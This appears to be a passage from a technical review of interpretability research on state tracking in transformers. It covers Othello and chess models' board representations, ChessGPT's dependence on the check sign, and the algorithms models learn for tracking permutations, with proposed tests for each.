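The two models look equally good without detours. The championship model's 0% for compression probably exaggerates its weakness, because many legal moves in expert play have a probability near the 1% threshold. If the model gives a move 1.1% after one opening and 0.9% after a transposed one, that counts as a failure. In random games every legal move is equally likely, and with 60 playable squares, each one's true probability is always above 1.6%. But the threshold can't explain the detour results, because the model chose illegal moves in those tests.

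The behavioural tests support the evidence from probes and edits that the model trained on random games represents the board and uses it. The championship model's different results are a reason for caution about ChessGPT, which was also trained on human games. Human games mostly reach sensible positions, where habits of play help a lot in predicting the next move, whereas random games reach strange positions where only the rules help. However, ChessGPT was trained on far more games than the championship model, which may have partly compensated for the narrower range of positions.

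General-purpose language models had similar problems with logic puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4, an older model, solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when Vafa and colleagues gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues the same way for both sets in only 21% of cases.

### Boards that share their legal moves

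A model may also sort boards into groups and treat all the boards in a group alike. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled move sequences, and recorded the labels it gave to other sequences. They repeated the process with 100 sets of labels. A model that generalises from the board should give the same label to sequences that reach the same board, but should not consistently do so for sequences that reach different boards.

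The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.703 out of 1 for treating equal boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. An untrained copy of the network scored 0.708 and 0.843, so on this test, training on Othello had not made the model better at recognising whether boards were the same or different.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the model was grouping boards by which moves are legal next. They split the pairs of different boards accordingly:

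| Pairs of different boards | Score for telling them apart |
|---|---|
| Same legal next moves | 0.458 |
| Different legal next moves | 0.625 |

The model confused boards more often when they allowed the same moves, as the hypothesis predicts. But boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a model that generalised from overall similarity would also confuse them more often. The grouping also explains little of the low overall score of 0.624, which is almost identical to the score for boards with different legal moves. Pairs with the same legal moves must therefore be rare, at around 1% or less.

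Another experiment supports the hypothesis more directly. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the predicted boards often had some squares wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true boards. The models had recovered the parts of the board that mattered for the next move.

Despite these results, the models may have had other information about the board. After fine-tuning on a larger dataset, the trained transformer predicted which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also conclude from seven language models that such models learn the board layout. The fine-tuning tests measure what a model generalises from most readily, and it may represent more than that.

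A model that groups positions by their legal moves does more than respond to a symbol, but less than represent the full board. No single token in an Othello record shows which moves are legal, so the model has to combine information from many earlier moves. But it does not need to track the colour of a disc that does not yet affect which moves are legal. That colour may matter two moves later, and a person who had forgotten it could not then work out the legal moves. A transformer can process the whole record again at every move, so it can leave the colour undetermined until it is relevant.

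A partly correct board representation matters for check because a legal reply depends on only part of the position. A model could work out the attacker's line and the squares that block it without encoding a distant pawn correctly. This model would fail a test that requires a perfect board, even though it wouldn't be relying on the "+" that marks check.

### Why unused squares are harder to read

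Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, attribute the middle case to how training works. They call an occupied Othello square useful at a given moment if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Training rewards only next-token prediction, so it is not obvious why a model would encode useless squares.

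Their answer begins with the gradient, the signal that tells the training algorithm how to change each parameter. For the residual stream at a particular position and layer, they split the gradient into three parts:

- The *direct* part comes from the prediction of the very next token and passes through that residual stream. It rewards information that helps immediately.
- The *pre-cached* part comes from later predictions. It reaches the stream through attention heads that look back at this position, and so rewards information that becomes useful later.
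- The *shared* part doesn't pass through this residual stream. It still affects what the stream contains, because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If a computation is useful at move 30, training on move 30 also changes what the network computes at move 20.

The three parts add up to the whole gradient. The direct part does not train the model to encode a useless square, but the other two parts still can.

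To measure this, Rofin and colleagues trained a 6-layer Othello model and fitted probes to find the direction that encodes each square. They then retrained the model from the same starting parameters, with the games in the same order, and measured how much each part of the gradient moved the encoding towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the total influence, where positive values mean that the part helped form the encoding.

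| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helped only with useful squares. Useless squares depended mostly on the shared part and slightly on the pre-cached part. The probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, probably because the last layers mainly compute the next prediction. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the pre-cached part during training, the model encoded the board much worse and learned the game less accurately.

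These results come from one training run of a small model, and the influence figures cover only the 16 central squares. The results do fit what Vafa and colleagues observed, since a model trained this way should be least reliable on squares that don't affect the next move.

The same reasoning applies to ChessGPT's replies to check. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless if an optimal next-token predictor could do without it. At the full stop before a reply, the "+" has already marked the check, so detecting it again from the pieces is useless in this sense, and the direct part of the gradient would not reinforce it. But because the network uses the same parameters at every position in the text, it could still repeat at the full stop the computation it uses to predict the "+". No one has measured these influences in a chess model.

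### Why legality and puzzle scores do not settle the question

Checks are too rare to have much effect on an overall legality score. ChessGPT's moves are legal 99.6% of the time, and the side to move is in check on about 7% of boards in comparable games. If every check sign were removed from its input and only 57.6% of its replies to check were legal, about 97% of its moves overall would still be legal, assuming nothing else changed.

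The score also depends on who chooses the positions. *chessLLM*, a hobby project's model with 94.4 million parameters, made legal moves 99.22% of the time when it played both sides. Against the engine Stockfish, it forfeited 24 of 60 games by making an illegal move. The model card attributes this to Stockfish steering the game into unfamiliar positions. That may be partly right, but small error rates also add up over a game. At 0.78% per move, 27% of games would contain an illegal move if the model had to make 40 moves in each. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* tested a large set of chess models, and all of them made illegal moves when given move sequences designed to provoke such errors.

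Puzzle scores have a different weakness. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a character-level model with 25 million parameters, only on chess positions, each paired with its best move. The best version was trained on about 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles. On new puzzles that require checkmate in one, two or three moves, it found a correct move in 84.6% of positions and solved 74.5% of whole puzzles. Its moves were legal 99.5% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter ChessGPT by Feng and colleagues found a correct move in only 27.9% of the same positions.

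Tang concludes that pattern-matching explains most of the impressive benchmark results of chess-trained language models. The experiment shows that a small model with no other abilities can get a high puzzle score, so such a score is poor evidence of a broad understanding of chess. But it doesn't show how KinGPT finds its moves. Tang kept the test positions out of the training data, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. It might match familiar mating patterns, compute attacks, or do both, and we can't tell which from a score for correct moves.

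KinGPT also provides no evidence about whether models track a game from its moves, because its input is FEN, a notation that lists the piece on every square. FEN has no check sign, so the model can get information about check only from the pieces.

Another version of KinGPT learned only from positions in games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself. It found a correct move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions, and 28.3% of its moves were legal. Tang takes this as evidence that the kind of position in the training data largely determines whether a model makes legal moves. But this version saw only 54,681 different positions, about 245 times fewer than the best version. The small number of positions could explain its failure just as well as their source. Training another version on the same number of puzzle positions would separate the two explanations.

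A large language model's evaluation of a chess position can also depend on the form in which the position is presented. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared models' evaluations before and after applying a board symmetry that should leave the position's value unchanged. The results are consistent with a model having learned one method for positions in their usual form and a less accurate one for transformed positions.

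### Applying the tests to check

Compression and distinction tests can't reveal that a model depends on the check sign when the games are written correctly. Every record that ends with White in check has a "+" after the last move, whatever the order of the earlier moves, and no other record does. A model that detects check only from the sign will therefore treat two records of the same check alike. To expose the dependence, a researcher has to edit the notation so that the sign no longer matches the position.

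The edited records are no longer valid PGN, and Vafa and colleagues' definitions cover only valid sequences, so the researcher has to define the state by the moves played rather than by the text. A record with the sign and one without it then represent the same state, and a model that tracks the state should reply to both in the same way.

Transpositions provide the baseline that this comparison needs. These two records continue the earlier example:

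`;1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 Bb4+ 4.`

`;1.c4 Nf6 2.d4 e6 3.Nf3 Bb4+ 4.`

Black's bishop attacks the king along the diagonal from b4 to e1. The king can't move, and all five of White's legal replies block the diagonal. The position is useful for testing a response to the sign because a general push towards king moves would produce an illegal move.

The researcher first measures how much the model's replies differ between the two move orders with the sign present. Some difference is likely even in a good model, since players who prefer one order may also prefer different replies. The researcher then deletes the sign from one record and measures how much the replies change. If deleting the sign changes the replies far more than changing the move order does, the model depends on the sign in particular. If both changes have large effects, the model is sensitive to the record in general, and the deletion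 result is weaker evidence that it depends on the sign. The bootcamp team found that ChessGPT chose the same move with and without the sign in 43.2% of positions, and in 63.0% after fine-tuning, but these figures lack a move-order baseline.

Deleting the check sign still gives the model a false cue that there is no check, so a large effect would not show that it cannot detect the attack. Comparing games that both lack the sign can help. In `;1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4 3.` and `;1.e4 e5 2.d4 Qh4 3.`, White is in check only in the first, so Nf3 is legal only in the second. A model that detects check only from the sign would have no check-related reason to avoid Nf3 in the first game. If ChessGPT consistently gives such moves less probability when they are illegal, across many pairs of positions, some information about the attack must influence its reply. The pairs need controls, because the changed move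 can also make Nf3 more or less attractive for reasons unrelated to check.

The taxi results suggest testing later moves as well as the first reply. The researcher could add the same legal reply by White and the same quiet move by Black to the records with and without the sign, then compare the moves the model gives for White. The check is over by then, so the missing sign should no longer matter. If the model still does worse on the record without the sign, deleting it has also disturbed how the model tracks the game or processes the text.

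One version of the test uses only correct PGN:

`;1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 Bb4+ 4.Bd2 Be7 5.`

`;1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 Bd6 4.Bd2 Be7 5.`

Both games reach the same position, in which White is not in check. The first record contains an old "+" from a check that White has already answered. If that sign still makes king moves more likely, the model's response to "+" is not limited to the latest move. ChessGPT will probably pass, because its training games contain many old check signs, and passing would not show that it detects check from the pieces. A failure would be informative, because neither record contains a false cue that could explain it.

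## Permutation tracking and its two learned solutions

Researchers who study a chess model have to guess which mechanisms it might use. Permutation tracking is a much smaller task, so they can specify the candidate mechanisms exactly and work out what each would look like inside a network. The model reads instructions for rearranging a few objects and must give the resulting order. It can always get part of the answer right by responding to each token in a fixed way, regardless of the current order.

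### A fixed response that halves the possibilities

A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a set of objects. The simplest kind is a swap, which exchanges the objects in two positions. Three objects have six possible orders, and three swaps might lead through them like this:

| Instruction | Order afterwards | Number of swaps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ABC | Even |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | BAC | Odd |
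| Swap positions 2 and 3 | BCA | Even |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | CBA | Odd |

The *parity* of an order is even or odd according to the number of swaps that lead to it from ABC. No order can be both, because every swap changes the number of letter pairs in reverse alphabetical order by an odd amount. Swapping two neighbours changes this number by exactly one, and swapping positions 1 and 3 has the same effect as three swaps of neighbours. ABC, BCA and CAB are even, while ACB, BAC and CBA are odd.

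A model can track parity with a single bit that it flips at every swap. The flip is the same whether the current order is ABC or CBA, so the model can make it without tracking the order. Parity narrows the six possible orders to three, so a model that tracked only parity and picked at random among those three would be right a third of the time.

The experiments below use swaps, two rotations (which move the first object to the end or the last object to the front), and an instruction that changes nothing. Only swaps change the parity, so the model has to distinguish them from the other instructions rather than just count the instructions in the list.

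### Choosing among the remaining three

Counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough to find the final order. The three swaps in the table produce CBA. If both swaps of positions 1 and 2 come first, the same three instructions produce ACB, which has the same parity as CBA.

A transformer would need about one layer per instruction to apply the instructions one at a time. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) outlines, in algebraic terms, a faster exact method for three objects. Once the model has computed the parity of the order, it only has to find the first object, because each object comes first in one even order and one odd order.

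Let A, B and C be 0, 1 and 2, with A following C. In an even order the letters run forwards, and in an odd order they run backwards. Swapping positions 1 and 2 therefore raises the number of the first object by one if the order was even and lowers it by one if the order was odd. Swapping positions 1 and 3 does the opposite, and swapping positions 2 and 3 leaves the first object in place. Starting from ABC, this gives

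first object = Σ (−1)^pᵢ vᵢ (mod 3),

where pᵢ is the number of swaps before instruction i, and vᵢ is +1, −1 or 0 for the three swaps in the order just described. The rotation that moves the first object to the end also has v = +1, and the other rotation has v = −1.

In the table, the three instructions contribute +1, 0 and +1. The total is 2, so C comes first, and the odd order that begins with C is CBA. If both swaps of positions 1 and 2 are done at the start, the contributions are +1, −1 and 0. The total is 0, so A comes first, and the odd order that begins with A is ACB.

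Attention can sum contributions from many positions at once, so this method needs only two rounds for a list of any length, one for the parities and one for the signed sum. The exact solution depends on the parity bit, even though that bit comes from a fixed response to tokens.

### Two solutions in trained models

Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three objects, and as many for five objects. They trained language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families to give the order after every step, using nine tenths of the sequences for training and the rest for analysis. Before looking inside the models, they described four algorithms and derived the pattern that each should leave under probing:

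| Algorithm | Layers for 100 instructions | Steps whose order a probe can read after layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential: apply one instruction per layer | About 100 | The first l |
| Parallel: compute everything in a fixed number of layers | The same for any length | All of them, after a fixed layer |
| Associative: combine blocks of instructions | 7 | The first 2ˡ |
| Parity-associative: compute parity first, then combine blocks for the rest | About 7 | The first 2ˡ, but parity for all steps after a few layers |

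The associative algorithm relies on the fact that a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃). The first layer combines neighbouring instructions into pairs, the next combines pairs into fours, and seven layers cover 128 instructions. For most of this process the network holds the net effect of each block of instructions rather than the current order of the objects, so a researcher who looked only for a running record of the order would miss the computation.

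Some of the trained models matched the associative pattern, and the rest matched the parity-associative one. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithms. The absence of the sequential algorithm is unsurprising, since these models have far fewer than 100 layers. The absence of the parallel pattern in models trained on three objects is more informative, because the two-round method above would produce that pattern.

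The activation patching experiments used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation. Each experiment copied the activations at one layer, for every position up to a chosen point, from one run into the other. In early layers, copying a short stretch was enough to restore the original answer, but in deeper layers the stretch had to be much longer because the first permutation's effect had moved into blocks that ended later in the sequence.

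Li, Guo and Andreas found that the two groups looked different only when the paired sequences led to orders of different parity. For these pairs, the parity-associative models had a middle region where patching moved the prediction towards the right answer but left its parity wrong. By then the last position had already collected the parity from the individual tokens, so restoring the earlier positions could no longer change it. This step appears at around layers 3 to 5 in the patching results, while probes detect parity at around layer 2.

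Some attention heads in these models attend mainly to odd permutations. Li, Guo and Andreas scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones:

| Objects | Two highest scores, parity-associative model | Highest score, associative model |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 90.1% and 86.4% | 3.3% |
| Five | 83.6% and 80.6% | 5.9% |

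The scores measure only where the heads attend, but together with the patching results they are good evidence that these models gather parity directly from tokens. It is less certain that the models match a complete algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas stress that although each of their algorithms must produce its pattern, a model showing that pattern may be doing something more complicated.

The groups also fail differently on long sequences. In associative models, accuracy on parity and on the full order dropped below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate at greater lengths than the full order did. These models generally did worse than associative models on longer sequences because the second part of their computation was less reliable than the fixed response to tokens.

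### What decides which solution a model learns

Model size had little effect on which solution a model learned, but models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different ones. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two solutions. Pythia models mostly learned the associative solution if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

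Earlier training could also influence which solution a model learned. Models that first learned to predict parity then learned the parity-associative solution, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models that first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents, where some permutations often occurred together, always learned the associative solution. Training on documents of random permutations had no such effect.

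In a further experiment, Li, Guo and Andreas trained five GPT-2 models on gradually longer sequences. After training on sequences of 25 instructions, all five gave perfect answers at that length. When the length rose to 50, two models handled the longer sequences and three did not, so perfect accuracy on short sequences had hidden two different mechanisms.

This is a reason for caution about ChessGPT, because all the results on its check sign come from one trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it. A second network, trained on the same games in a different order, might differ in how much it relies on the sign and how much on the position.

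### How few layers an exact solution needs

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved how many layers a transformer needs to track a state without error. The results cover any *finite automaton*, a system with a fixed number of states in which each token determines how the state changes. Let n be the number of states and T the length of the input.

| Type of automaton | Layers that suffice | Conditions |
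|---|---|---|
| Any | Proportional to log T | Layer width grows with n, up to n² |
| Solvable | At most of order n² log n, whatever T is | Width can grow exponentially with n or faster, and also grows with T |
| Position on a line with a wall at each end | 2, whatever n and T are | Width grows with n and T; the network can take maximums |
| Not solvable | No fixed number works for all lengths | Width is at most polynomial in T, numerical precision is of order log T, and an unproved conjecture holds |

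An automaton is *solvable*, roughly, if it breaks down into simple counters and memory cells, each depending only on the ones before it. The automaton that tracks three objects is solvable because it breaks down into a parity counter followed by a modulo 3 counter that adds or subtracts depending on the parity. The automaton for four objects is also solvable, but the one for five is not. Most complexity theorists believe the conjecture in the last row, that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than certain circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

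The first result uses the same doubling idea as the associative algorithm. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) strengthened that result by showing that logarithmic depth is enough even for highly uniform transformers, so the solution doesn't need a separate construction for each input length.

A shallow solution can therefore be completely correct. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the input length, so the term does not imply that the solution makes errors. In research on shortcut learning, however, the word suggests that a solution is unreliable outside the training data. The dispute over heuristics in Othello-GPT partly depends on this distinction.

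### Exact on paper, approximate after training

To test whether training can find a solution, Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 tokens. For every automaton, including the shuffling of five objects, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same distribution, though training was unstable. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, since the models saw at most a million sequences, and even an alphabet of two symbols allows 2¹⁰⁰.

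The same models did badly on unusual sequences. In one task, the model reads zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. Each symbol was equally likely in training, so a sequence of 100 symbols almost always had between 35 and 65 ones. Accuracy fell as Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of ones, and the errors were concentrated at counts that were rare in training.

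They suggest that the model uses attention to add up the ones and an MLP to determine whether the total is even or odd. This method is exact, but the MLP learns the conversion only for totals that occur often enough in training. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes another shallow method, in which a network finds the parity of each pair of symbols, then of each group of four, and so on. This avoids large totals but requires more layers for longer inputs.

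The transformers also failed on sequences longer than those in training. Varying the position numbers during training only partly fixed this. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every token, stayed accurate in both tests. Transformers that learned to write out the state after each step and gave more weight to recent tokens did too.

By these definitions, responding to "+" can be an exact way for ChessGPT to detect check in correct PGN, which always marks check with that sign. ChessGPT's errors on text without the sign resemble the parity model's errors on rare totals. Each network uses an intermediate quantity that is reliable only on text like its training data.

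### When training stops at parity

More recent experiments have produced models that do little more than give the fixed response. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained 4-layer transformers from random weights on sequences of 100 permutations. The models tracked the exact order of the objects only briefly at the start of each sequence. After that, when a model trained on three objects had the parity right, it chose the right order about 33.3% of the time, the same as guessing among the three orders with that parity.

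Four objects have 24 orders, 12 of each parity, so guessing among the orders with the correct parity would succeed one time in twelve, or 8.33% of the time. Zhang and Li trained one such model for five million updates. Beyond the first few positions, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, and when it did, it chose the right order 8.28% of the time. It tracked only the first nine positions exactly.

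Zhang and Li also shuffled the earlier instructions, which hardly changed the models' predictions beyond the range where they are exact. They proved that a model that ignores the order of the instructions can determine with certainty only the parity of the result. With three objects and uniformly random instructions, such a model's best possible accuracy approaches one third as the list grows. The models' plateau therefore fits a mechanism that ignores order, and this prediction has no free parameters.

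Depth may explain part of the contrast with the models of Li, Guo and Andreas, because combining blocks in four layers covers only 16 instructions. But it cannot be the full explanation, since training did not find the two-round method for three objects, which should fit into a network of about this depth.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures how many steps a model can track the even permutations of five objects, which also form a non-solvable automaton. Models with 2, 4 and 8 layers tracked about 8, 30 and 110 steps. The 8-layer model may be able to track more, since the longest inputs had 128 steps. Models that wrote down the running result after every step succeeded at every length tested.

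The limits on depth thus apply to what a model does in one pass, before it writes anything. A model that writes out intermediate steps can still fail. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), ten models read five documents that each described 1,000 events in which things swapped rooms. With reasoning alone, three models solved all five documents, while five solved at most one.

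It is also unclear whether language models use either of the two learned solutions on ordinary text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied models that read about objects moving between boxes and then had to give the contents of one box. Probes found no sign that the models processed the changes one by one across layers. The models seem to have gathered the relevant changes in parallel at the last token, which led to errors.

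### What carries over to chess

The method carries over best. A researcher can write down each hypothesis about ChessGPT and derive its predictions for probing and patching before looking inside the network, as with the three routes from the check to the reply. Separating the patching pairs by parity also has a counterpart in chess. In one set of pairs, both texts would have a "+" but the attacking pieces would differ. In the other set, only one text of each pair would have a "+". If ChessGPT stores the fact of being in check separately from the details of the attack, patching at some layers may transfer one without the other.

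A list of hypotheses about how a network detects a check would be much less complete than the one for permutations, because no one has catalogued the possible methods. Even the initial list for permutations had gaps. Li, Guo and Andreas knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm, and Zhang and Li then found a model that sorted the 24 orders of four objects into six groups of four, which gives more information than parity but does not identify the exact order.

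The accuracy of a partial solution is also harder to interpret in chess. With three objects, a model that tracks only parity has an accuracy of one third. The accuracy of a chess model that overlooks a check is the accidental rate b, which depends on the position and nobody has measured for ChessGPT.

The theorems have little bearing on real chess games. A network whose width grows with the number of states is infeasible because chess has too many possible positions. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, did prove that tracking chess moves in UCI notation is as hard as tracking five objects. Their construction places a rook and four queens on Black's back rank and swaps two of them with a series of 12 moves, counting both sides. But the proof concerns arbitrarily long games unlike those people play, whereas ChessGPT reads at most 1,023 characters.

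Merrill and colleagues add that standard notation may make the task easier. One likely reason is that PGN names the moving piece, which a model reading UCI has to work out from earlier moves. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) places tasks in an easier class than unrestricted state tracking if their updates write a stated value. PGN's piece letters, capture signs and check signs all give the model information it would otherwise have to track.

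*Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking games exactly, includes whose turn it is and the remaining castling rights in the chess state. The turn depends only on the parity of the number of moves so far. A player who has moved the king can never castle again, so one earlier token can be enough to show that the player has lost that right. A model can get these parts of the state right with fixed responses to tokens, even if it tracks the pieces in some other way.

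Chess training also provides less information about the state, because ChessGPT learns only from the next character, while the permutation models received the correct state after every step. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers learned to follow shuffled variables in a program only when the training text revealed the variables' values often. Liu and colleagues likewise found that transformers trained on permutations of five objects did worse when the training data revealed fewer of the states.

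The largest difference from ChessGPT is that the parity response has no redundant symbol to use. Deleting any instruction that moves an object changes the correct answer. A closer imitation would print "e" or "o" after every instruction to mark the parity of the current order. After training, a researcher would delete only the last mark and ask for the order. A model that computes parity itself should still answer correctly. A model that finds the first object but takes the parity from the last mark should have two candidates left and choose correctly half the time. Because "e" and "o" are both explicit, a missing mark would not be a false cue, unlike a missing "+".
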